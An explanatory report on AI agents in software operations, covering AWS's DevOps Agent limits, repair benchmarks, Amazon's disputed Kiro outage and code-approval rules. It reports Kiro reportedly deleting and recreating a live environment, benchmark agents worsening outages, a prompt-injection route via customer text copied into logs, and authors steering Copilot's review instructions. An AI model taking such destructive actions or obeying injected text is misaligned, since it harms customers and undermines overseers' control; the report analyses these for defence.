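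Since August 25, 2026, the agent has been able to make changes that an operator explicitly requests, if the team turns this feature on. Takayama (2026) turned it on a few days later and quotes the rules from AWS's guide in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. An administrator first gives the agent a role that limits what it can do. AWS's ready-made policy for this role is broad, with exceptions mainly for managing identities and accounts. But an operator must approve every change, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for only that operation and those resources. It refuses some operations even with approval, including deleting resources.

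Takayama tested two faults. In the first, he deleted the network rule that let an application reach its database. The agent's plan included the operation that would restore the rule, but the agent couldn't run it because AWS didn't yet support it. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application recovered. Two tests are too few to measure how often the agent is right, but they show that the limits take effect outside the model.

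The agent logs its reasoning steps and actions in a journal that it can't edit afterwards, and CloudTrail records which operator approved each change. After an incident, the team can use these records to find out what the agent did and who approved it.

Attackers can also use logs for prompt injection. A customer of the web shop could type instructions for AI agents into the delivery notes, and an error message might copy them into the log. Before August, AWS listed the agent's inability to change resources among its defences against such attacks. A team that lets the agent change resources gives up part of that defence and relies more on the approver, who should check the original measurements as well as the agent's summary.

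### How well agents repair live systems

AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks from 2025, put faults into running applications and asked agents to deal with them. AIOpsLab scored agents separately on detecting a fault, locating it, identifying its cause and repairing it. ITBench counted an incident as repaired when its alert cleared, which made some tasks too easy. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that kept restarting programs could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems.

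The SREGym benchmark has 90 problems, including 34 from two older benchmarks. The agent has 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis and then repair the system. A language model grades the diagnosis using a nine-question checklist, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in conditions more like a very bad shift, with about 60 faults over an hour and around six active at a time. Nobody told the agent when a fault began. It received alerts every two minutes and had to group them into incidents, find the causes and repair them.

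*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent up to an hour for each of 20 repairs. After the agent stops, the benchmark sends fresh traffic for three minutes. It also checks that the repair lasts, for example by restarting the affected service, and that the agent hasn't damaged data or changed anything outside its task.

| Benchmark | Best detection | Best diagnosis | Best repair |
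|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, 34 older problems | Not scored | 76.5% | 83.3% |
| SREGym, 13 new kinds of failure | Not scored | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| SRE-Marathon | 77.5% (linking a fault to its alerts) | 49.1% | 2.4% |
| Incident-Arena | Not scored | Not scored | 64.3% |

The best figures in a row may belong to different agents, and the SREGym rows cover runs without added disturbances. None of the three studies tested Microsoft's or AWS's agent. The Incident-Arena figure comes from a team led by a company, Abundant AI. It is based on only 20 tasks, so each task changes a score by five points.

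SRE-Marathon's 2.4% mostly reflects how badly agents cope with speed and overload. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it, and Tian and colleagues used two inexpensive models. One agent that resolved no faults completely in the full test resolved 16.7% in shorter runs with five faults. Still, a fixed set of rules with no language model had the best repair rate. Some agents also made matters worse, and with one of them customers experienced about 50% more errors and delays than when nobody intervened.

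A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct. In SREGym, agents repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, sometimes by matching a familiar symptom with a familiar remedy. A restart, for example, may restore service but leave the fault in place. Repairs can also go wrong after a correct diagnosis. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action.

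### Notify, roll back or let the agent choose

When the alarm goes off, the shop has three options.

| Response | What has to be right | Main advantage | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the engineer on call | Her judgement | She may know things the metrics don't show | Customers wait while she wakes up and reads |
| Roll back by a fixed rule | The finding that the new version is worse | It takes minutes and works the same way each time | A false alarm delays a good release |
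| Let an agent choose a fix | The cause, the remedy and its execution | It can deal with faults that no release caused | The agent changes something that was working |

Waiting to respond to an anomaly does more harm after the full release than during the canary. Suppose a checkout service gets 10 requests a second and a new version raises its error rate from 1.0% to 1.5%. In half an hour, that causes about two extra failures if only 2% of visitors have the new version, and 90 if everyone has it. Notifying someone may therefore be enough during the canary.

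Rolling back to a known version is the safest automatic action because it doesn't depend on a diagnosis. The team knows how the old version behaves because it was recently serving customers. A rollback needs no new code, and the pipeline can release the new version again if the alarm was false. An agent that chooses a fix may create a combination of code and settings that nobody has run. People dispute how much an agent's choice of action contributed to Amazon's Cost Explorer outage, which the next section covers.

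Two runs of SRE-Marathon show how the extra freedom can delay a repair. Both had a faulty version label that required a rollback. In one, an agent that used fixed rules to group the alerts rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In the other, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two ineffective settings changes and a patch that the benchmark's policy rejected. It reached the rollback two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the repair to count.

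A rollback helps only if the release caused the problem. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of severe incidents. Many of the others came from sources such as infrastructure and dependencies. In Microsoft's training exercise *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent*, an application starts returning errors because it has lost an authorization, so the previous version would fail too. An agent can find such a cause and tell the engineer that a rollback won't help.

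### When a rollback does damage

After a rollback, the old version may misread data that the new version saved. Suppose a shop's new version stores order totals in cents instead of euros, so it saves a €12.40 order as 1240. The old version reads this as €1,240 and may refund that amount to a customer who returns the goods. Nothing crashes, so the error rate looks normal.

The canary release has the same problem, because both versions use one database while 98% of visitors are still on the old version. The shop should make the change in steps. It first adds a second column for cents and has the new version write to both columns. Later versions read only the new column. The team deletes the old column when it no longer expects to roll back, and a rollback is safe until then. Before the deletion, the team should switch off automatic rollback to any version that needs the old column.

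Letting an agent improvise database repairs is also risky. Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

A rollback can be unsafe for other reasons. It may restore a security hole that the release closed, or a password that the team has since revoked. It may also fail to end an overload. Clark and colleagues describe failures in which a short disturbance makes requests time out, and the system's retries sustain the overload after the disturbance has passed. If a release triggers such a failure, the old version may face the same retries after a rollback. The team should therefore decide before the release, when nobody is in a hurry, whether the pipeline may undo it automatically, and record that decision with the release.

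### Development, staging and production

The same error rate means different things in different environments.

| | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | One developer's requests | Scripts and testers | Real customers, with peaks and odd behaviour |
| Data | Invented | Test data that resembles the real thing | Real orders and payments |
| Cost of a wrong action | A few minutes of work | A delayed release | Lost sales, wrong charges, damaged records |
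| Time for a person to answer | She is already there | Often hours | Minutes, possibly at night |
| Reasonable response | Explain the fault to the developer | Let the agent try repairs | Roll back by rule if it is safe; otherwise ask a person |

Statistical comparisons are of little use before production. With 500 scripted requests per version, error rates of 1.0% and 1.5% might produce 5 and 8 errors, a difference that could easily be chance. Staging needs exact checks instead, such as whether a €50.00 basket ships free. In June, AWS (2026) released a preview of an agent that reviews changes and tests the application before release. Its report can include a recommendation to block the release or a notice that there is insufficient data.

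An agent's record in staging is weak evidence of how it will perform in production. A restart that does no harm in staging, where the orders are invented, may interrupt hundreds of real payments in production. Microsoft recommends Autonomous mode for staging and development, and AWS re:Post advises teams to give each environment a separate agent space with its own permissions. If both environments share one set of credentials, an agent that confuses their names could restart production while trying to repair staging.

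## Amazon's production outages and the dispute over AI's part in them

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lost access for about 13 hours to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their spending. In March 2026, Amazon's retail business reviewed a run of outages on its shopping site. Both times, the Financial Times, citing employees or internal documents, reported that AI tools had played a part, and Amazon publicly disputed the report. The two cases involve different kinds of mistake. Neither is connected with the much larger AWS outage of October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

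### The Cost Explorer interruption

*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) gave the first public account, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes to the system, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

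Rebuilding an environment is an ordinary repair in development. Teams often describe an environment in files, so a tool can build a fresh copy without the settings that have accumulated in the old one. If the web shop's staging copy misbehaves, rebuilding it might take the team ten minutes. In production, the shop is closed until the rebuild finishes, and if the order database is part of the environment, the orders are lost unless there is a backup. Quinn (2026) writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Kiro did its rebuild through CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building environments from such files, but he gives no source for this.

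Amazon replied that the cause was user error: a misconfigured role (the set of permissions a person or program takes on to do a job). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that only one service in one of its 39 regions had failed and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

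AWS told The Decoder, for its article *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, that the fault was in one of its two regions in mainland China. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, objects that Cost Explorer failed for the whole mainland China part of AWS.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Three employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant, was involved in an earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then acknowledged the event but said it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*. Too little is public to say what the assistant did.

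### Testing the claim "user error, not AI"

Together, the accounts of the Cost Explorer interruption give this chain of events.

| What happened | Who says so | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's role carried more permissions than expected | Amazon | A narrower role |
| Kiro acted with the engineer's permissions | Employees | Fewer permissions for the agent than for the engineer |
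| Nobody else had to approve the change | Employees | The second person's approval that such changes normally need |
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Four people familiar with the matter | A different choice, or a block on deletion |

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's public reply neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The accounts are otherwise consistent. The broad role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why anyone would delete a live system to repair it. If the four people are right, the agent made that decision. As Amazon argues, an engineer with the same role could have made it too, but she would probably have known that customers were using the system. Either a better decision or a role too narrow to permit Kiro's command would have prevented the harm that day.

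The two explanations point to different remedies. If the only problem was a misconfigured role, AWS should check everyone's roles, and agents need no special treatment. If the agent's judgement was also a problem, the agent should have fewer permissions than the engineer who starts it, even when her role is correct. The second remedy covers more cases, because an on-call engineer may need permission to delete things, and a correctly configured role would still pass that permission on to the agent.

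Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but users can configure which actions it may take, and Amazon didn't say whether this engineer had kept the default. If Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, the prompt didn't prevent the deletion, and other teams should rely less on such prompts. If the engineer had switched the prompt off, AWS should ask why that was possible in production.

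Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It gave no counts, and with few incidents such evidence would be hard to find. If people caused 10 outages in 10,000 production changes and agents caused one in 500, the agents' rate would be twice as high. But with one fewer outage the agents' rate would be zero, and with one more it would be four times the rate for people.

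### Inherited permissions and the alternatives

When the web shop's engineer starts an agent from her own command line, the agent often works through her login. The cloud provider may then be unable to tell whether she or the agent sent a command to delete a database, and the log shows her name either way. This arrangement needs no setup, and the agent can't do anything that she couldn't. But the agent gets all her permissions for every task, including some that she has only for rare emergencies and knows when not to use.

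AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in a November 2026 blog post that an agent should "at most" inherit its operator's permissions and in many cases should have far fewer, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*. He was writing about AI safety in general, but his advice is closer to the remedy that the employees' account suggests than to Amazon's reply in February.

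The shop has several alternatives to sharing the engineer's full permissions.

| Arrangement | How it works | If the agent tries to delete production | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The agent has its own login, with only the rights its tasks need | The command fails unless someone gave the agent that right | Teams add rights when a task fails and may never remove them |
| Short-lived access | The agent receives rights for one task, which expire after, say, 30 minutes | The command fails if the rights have expired or don't cover deletion | It doesn't help if the task's rights include deletion |
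| Plan shown first | A tool lists what it will create, change or delete, then waits | A person can see the deletion before it happens | The person may approve without reading |
| Deletion protection | The system rejects deletion until someone changes a setting | The command fails, whoever sent it | An agent with enough rights can change the setting |
| Separate production access | Staging and production have different credentials | The command fails if the agent has only staging credentials | Somebody else has to repair production |

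Giving the agent a separate identity works best if the system allows an action only when both the agent's role and the engineer's role permit it. Then an engineer's role that was too broad, as at AWS, would not by itself let the agent delete anything. The log would also record whether the agent or the engineer had acted.

Approving a plan protects production only if the tool carries out that exact plan. Otherwise, a person could approve a longer timeout and the agent could run a different command. The tool should also list deletions first, because an approver can easily miss "delete order database" among 60 routine changes.

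Deletion protection is probably the simplest safeguard against a repeat of the Cost Explorer interruption, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement during the repair. Only a role that neither the engineer nor the agent uses for daily work should be able to turn it off. It only prevents deletion, so an agent could still overwrite every price in the shop's database. AWS's DevOps Agent combines several of these limits.

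Production access deserves the same scrutiny when no agent is involved. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production. In 2025, a malicious prompt got into Amazon Q's extension for a code editor, and AWS traced the problem to a GitHub token with too much access. This supports Amazon's argument that poor access control is a general problem, but an agent that inherits too much access creates another way for damage to occur.

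### The March 2026 review of the retail outages

Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in early March. On March 2, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. On March 5, the site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't pay, see prices or open their accounts. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported losses at 120,000 orders on March 2 and 6.3 million on March 5. Amazon attributed the six-hour outage to a faulty software deployment.

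Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting on March 10. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that a briefing note it had seen for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

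Someone removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) credits the Financial Times with discovering this, while a later Fortune article (2026) credits CNBC. The published reports don't establish whether the removal corrected a mistaken draft or hid an embarrassing one.

Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems had then let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and specifically denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

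The two accounts are partly compatible because they cover different periods and different kinds of AI use. Amazon counted outages within about a week, while Roytburg reports that the draft described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. An "AI-assisted change" can also include code that an engineer wrote by hand after asking an AI tool for advice. The note could therefore be right about a longer trend even if Amazon is right that none of that week's outages involved AI-written code.

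The accounts of senior sign-off are harder to reconcile. Treadwell may have announced a rule that Amazon never put into effect, but this is a guess. Amazon reportedly did tighten approvals in another way, with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers on these systems had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider's report on internal documents. If the reset applied to every change on those systems, Amazon could truthfully deny that it had a new approval rule specifically for AI users.

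The AI tool in the wiki incident had much less authority than Kiro in December. By Amazon's account, it only gave advice, the lowest of the four degrees of delegation, and a person acted on it. Narrower permissions for the tool wouldn't have prevented the outage. Showing the wiki page's age next to the advice and using a canary release would have given better protection. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, which may help with the bad advice but doesn't by itself limit how far the next mistake can spread.

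### What peer review and senior sign-off would catch

After the Cost Explorer interruption, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack notes that AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The protection also depends on what the peer approves. A colleague who approves an engineer's access for the afternoon may catch a role that is too broad for the job, but an agent using that access can still delete something an hour later. She could stop the deletion if she had to approve each change, but then she would need to be available for every repair, including those at night.

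Reviewing only risky changes would take less work. In the web shop, an agent could restart one copy of the checkout on its own, but would need a colleague's approval to delete a database or change access rights. The colleague doesn't have to be senior, but needs to know the system well enough to recognize a dangerous command.

The senior sign-off described in the briefing note would have caught different mistakes. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki page was out of date, or noticed that the change could affect the whole site. But somebody first has to recognize the change as AI-assisted, and an engineer who types the code herself after reading an AI tool's answer may not think to label it that way. The rule also leaves out senior engineers' own changes, and sign-off on code wouldn't stop an agent that runs commands directly in production, as Kiro reportedly did.

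Senior review of every AI-assisted change can take substantial time. Suppose eight junior and mid-level engineers on a team each make five such changes a week. If a senior engineer spends 15 minutes on each of the 40 changes, that takes 10 hours, a quarter of a normal working week. If only four of the changes affect payments or another critical system, reviewing those takes one hour. It therefore makes more sense to base the requirement for senior review on what a change can damage than on whether AI helped to write it. The 90-day reset took this approach by selecting critical systems.

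Both remedies also need people with time to review. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Engineers told the Financial Times that their units faced more urgent incidents each day because of the cuts, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages. An employee quoted in PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* called the daily workload "untenable". Quinn argues that Amazon is asking for more review while laying off the people who could do it. A later section covers the evidence on how such workloads affect reviewers.

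Amazon could also reduce the pressure on engineers to hand work to agents. At the time of the Cost Explorer report, employees said the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking this closely. Such a target gives engineers a reason to use an agent even for a production repair they could do more safely themselves. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasize results for customers over how much AI they use.

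## Rules that require a second person to approve a change

Whoever writes a change should not be able to release it alone. Auditors call this separation of duties, and it is much older than software. In many companies, the employee who orders goods can't also approve the invoice. In a pipeline, separation of duties usually means that a colleague must approve a pull request before the change is merged into the main code.

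A second reader may notice a mistake the author missed. A dishonest developer who wants to redirect refunds to himself needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. An attacker who has stolen one developer's login can't get a change through without approval from a second account.

These rules work only if the second person is someone other than the author, not the author using another account. The reviewer needs to understand the code, have time to read it and be free to refuse approval. The reviewer doesn't have to outrank the author, although Amazon's sign-off rule reportedly requires that.

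The second reviewer shouldn't overlook the same things as the author or the other reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 faulty changes. If their misses are independent, about 9 get past both, but if they always overlook the same faults, all 30 do. Two agents built on the same model may well miss the same faults, so adding the second could help less than its score when tested alone suggests.

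An AI reviewer also protects against fraud and stolen accounts differently from a human reviewer. Nobody can bribe it, but anyone who can edit its instructions can influence its decisions. An attacker with a stolen login can keep rewording a change until the AI approves it, whereas a colleague would probably start asking questions after a few attempts.

### PCI DSS and its exception for automated review

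Companies that handle payment card data have to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. PCI SSC, the council that publishes the standard, says version 4.0.1 clarified the previous text without adding or deleting requirements.

WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces the PCI DSS requirement for a second person. If a company reviews its own software manually, the reviewer must know secure coding and review techniques and cannot be the code's author. Management must then approve the change before release. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* paraphrases the standard and says "management" can mean anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. A manual review therefore involves at least two people besides the author.

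Requirement 6.2.3, the broader rule, accepts manual reviews, automated reviews or a combination, according to WithPCI. Because of the condition at the start of 6.2.3.1, a company that relies entirely on automated review doesn't have to meet it. These passages don't mention AI, so they don't settle whether a language model counts as an automated process. The company would have to convince its assessor, who examines evidence that each change was properly reviewed.

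The manual rule has a gap too. It requires review by "individuals other than the originating code author" but doesn't address code that an agent wrote. The developer who asked for the change could claim to be the independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but not if she counts as the author because she gave the instructions.

Other parts of PCI DSS apply whichever kind of review a company chooses. Under Requirement 6.5.1, authorized parties must approve production changes, and the approval must be documented. Requirement 6.5.3 requires access controls that separate production from pre-production environments. Requirement 6.5.4 requires separate roles for people, so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production. Small teams whose members do several jobs may instead use other procedures that provide accountability. These requirements don't require the authorized party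 to be human. But a company whose coding agent held credentials for both staging and production would struggle to show that it had separated the two environments.

### SLSA, which counts only people

SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software against tampering, is much clearer. Its *Source* sets out four levels for how an organization manages its code. At level 4, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so an AI can't be one of the two.

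The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent uploads a change from its own account, two people have to review it. If the agent uses a developer's login, the records list the developer as the uploader, so one colleague's review is enough even if the developer never read the code. The requirements don't discuss this case, but it is another reason to give agents separate identities.

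Approval must cover the final version, so if an agent edits the change after the review, people must review the edit too. The code host must also clearly show reviewers what the change will do. If a team turns the rule off in an emergency and merges something, it has to restart its record of continuous enforcement from a later version.

Organizations may exempt a "trusted robot" from the two-person rule. SLSA gives Dependabot and bots that move code between repositories as examples. Such a robot must act only in explicitly defined contexts, and it must be impossible for one person to influence its identity or code. A general coding agent fits this description poorly, because one developer's prompt largely determines what it writes. However, the definition mentions the robot's code but not its prompts, so a team could argue that its agent qualifies. The agent's changes would then get less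 review, but the agent still wouldn't count as a trusted person.

### NIST, which leaves the choice to the organization

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes recommended practices for writing secure software. The latest revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), is a draft. NIST planned to finish it by March 31, 2026, but its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as final when it was last updated on April 13. The draft adds practices for continuous improvement and reliable updates, including canary releases and rollbacks. Its listed changes don't include the practice on code review.

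That practice distinguishes code review, in which "a person looks directly at the code", from code analysis, in which tools look for problems with or without a person's help. By these definitions, an AI reviewer performs analysis. But the organization decides whether to use review, analysis or both, so it can follow the practice without any person reading the code. The framework doesn't address whether an AI's approval may permit a merge.

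Some of the optional examples involve more human control than others. One has the code's owner review and approve every change that others make. Another has developers check their own code, but only in addition to checks by "other people or tools". Booth and colleagues also suggest using access controls to separate development environments from each other and from production. Another example lets a team automate decisions based on its security criteria, provided it reviews the process periodically.

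In July 2026, CIS and SAFECode (2026), two software security organizations, updated a guide based on the framework. The guide recommends the same testing, review and validation for AI-generated code as for human-written code. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether one agent may review another's code.

### How GitHub and GitLab enforce approval

Teams can set these rules in their code host. A team can require a certain number of approvals before a merge. It can also keep a file that lists the owners of each folder, and require an owner to approve any change to that folder. In the web shop, every change to the checkout could need approval from the payments team.

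Protected environments can require another approval after the merge. On GitHub, a team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers for production, and one of them must approve a deployment before its job starts and receives the production credentials. GitLab also supports named approvers for deployments. On both hosts, a team can prevent people from approving deployments they started. This second approval limits the damage from a bad merge, but an approver who sees only a version number is mostly approving the timing of the release rather than its contents.

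GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, leaves comments by default, and GitHub says these don't count toward the required approvals. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot approve changes (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). According to GitHub, Copilot's approval then satisfies the rule just as a teammate's would. Administrators can limit the feature to certain file paths, so the web shop could let Copilot approve changes to the documentation but not to the checkout. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, and the feature is still in public preview.

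When Copilot reviews a pull request, it takes the project's review instructions from the branch with the proposed changes. GitHub presents this as a way to test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets an author, human or AI, change the instructions Copilot uses to review that same pull request, which makes the review less independent. If Copilot can approve changes, the team should exclude instruction files from the paths it may approve.

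GitHub has a stricter rule for the person who assigns the work. If a developer asks Copilot to create a pull request, her own approval doesn't count and someone else must approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that this ensures an independent review before the merge.

GitHub's documentation states this rule only for Copilot. If the developer uses another company's agent, and it opens the pull request from its own bot account, GitHub may have no record of who gave the instructions, so her approval could count. GitLab by default prevents the creator of a merge request from approving it, and a team can extend this to anyone who added commits. Both checks are based on accounts, so a developer who only wrote the prompt may still be able to approve the change. GitLab also accepts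 approvals from automated accounts such as Cloudflare's bot.

Before the review begins, a person must also, by default, allow the pipeline to run on Copilot's changes, because the pipeline's jobs may have access to credentials. This doesn't count as approving the change. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to skip this step, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Skipping it gives the agent faster test results but removes a chance to notice that the agent has edited the pipeline's configuration.

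### One request, two agents and one click

Suppose the web shop's developer asks an agent to correct the shipping charge in the invoice module. The agent opens a pull request from its own account, a second agent reviews the change and finds nothing wrong, and the developer approves it. The history shows three names, although the developer is the only person involved.

Her approval isn't independent of the request either. If she wrongly believes that free shipping starts above €50, she will ask for the wrong rule. The first agent may write it, the second may confirm that the code matches the request, and she will then approve what she asked for. The example therefore contains at most one human judgment, and none from anyone independent of the request, although it counts differently under the rules.

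| Rule | Human judgments that count | Can the change go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, manual review | One if the agent is the author; none if the developer is | No. Management must also approve, and a new reviewer may be necessary |
| PCI DSS, automated review | None needed for the review itself | Only if the assessor accepts the AI review and an authorized party approves the release |
| SLSA, level 4 | One, the developer's | No. A second trusted person must review it |
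| NIST's framework | None required | Yes, if the organization has chosen analysis alone |
| GitHub, one approval required, Copilot approvals off | None | No. A colleague must approve |
| GitHub, one approval required, Copilot approvals on | None | Yes, if Copilot approves |

The GitHub rows assume that both agents are Copilot. In the last row, the AI reviewer's approval counts but the developer's doesn't, so the change can reach the main code without any human approval that counts. GitHub mentions no exception for changes that Copilot also wrote. Requiring two approvals would fix this, because Copilot could supply only one and a colleague of the developer would have to supply the other. Requiring approval from a human code owner would also work, as long as the owner isn't the developer who made the request.

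For the checkout, the shop should use SLSA's definition of a trusted person and add GitHub's restriction on the requester. SLSA alone would let the developer be one of the two reviewers of a change she had requested, with a colleague as the other. GitHub's restriction would prevent that, but by itself it doesn't guarantee that the other approver is human.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

None of these approval rules shows whether the approver judged the change or simply trusted the agent. Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses this problem more directly by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

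The article contains a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, not build pipelines as such. High-risk uses include many systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent doesn't become high-risk merely because it reviews code. If a bank uses a review agent while building an AI system that assesses loan applicants, Article 14 applies to the loan system, but it doesn't by itself require a person to approve each change to that system's code.

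The EU has also postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the law and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Until then, and afterwards for most pipelines, it is up to the software team to give approvers enough time and information to disagree with an agent.

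## What happens to human review when AI writes and reviews more code

Approval rules assume that the approver has time to read the change. At one mid-sized software company, approvers ran short of that time within a year. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

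An active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. Over the same period, the share that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%.

The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Directly comparing users with non-users would have been misleading because early adopters had already been much more productive. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, the researchers would attribute about four of her six additional pull requests to AI. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46 at the usage levels of April 2026. The rest of the rise to 2.09 reflects trends across the whole company. Even the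 1.46 is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever caused it. More developers were also active by the end, so the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

### Where the additional pull requests went

The next table shows the outcomes of every 100 pull requests before the increase and of the corresponding 310 after it. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from He and colleagues' rounded percentages and the 3.1-fold growth.

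| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests in total than before, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. But people approved most of the additional changes without comment or didn't review them, and the number with no human review grew about ninefold. By the end of the period, AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%, and the company had recently begun to approve some changes automatically.

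A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found no problems, so these figures can't show how many approvals were given without careful reading. The study measured elapsed time, which includes nights and meetings, rather than reading time. An AI-written pull request took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than a similar-sized one by the same author in the same month.

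At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all pull requests took at least 66 hours. This delay later shrank because more changes bypassed human review, not because reviewers got faster. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

### What a flat revert rate can show

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. It might have risen if thinner review were letting many more bugs through. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%.

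The revert rate is reasonable evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence about slower damage. As with Anthropic's figures for its Claude Code team, the number of reverts can grow even when their share of pull requests is flat or falling. At this company, AI use was associated with about 1.4 times as many reverts per developer as before, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

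Developers also often repair a bug with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, a larger increase than for any other type, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. This suggests that these developers were busier in general, not mainly with repairs.

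Some faults take longer to notice. The web shop's invoices could be €4.90 too high for months before an accountant compares them with the checkout. At the company in the study, the share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, which means many were only a few months old when the data ended.

### Too little time

Suppose a reviewer at the web shop gets 20 changes a week and spends 30 minutes on each, or 10 hours in total. At 2.09 times the volume, she gets about 42. If she still has 10 hours, each change gets

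600 minutes ÷ 41.8 ≈ 14 minutes.

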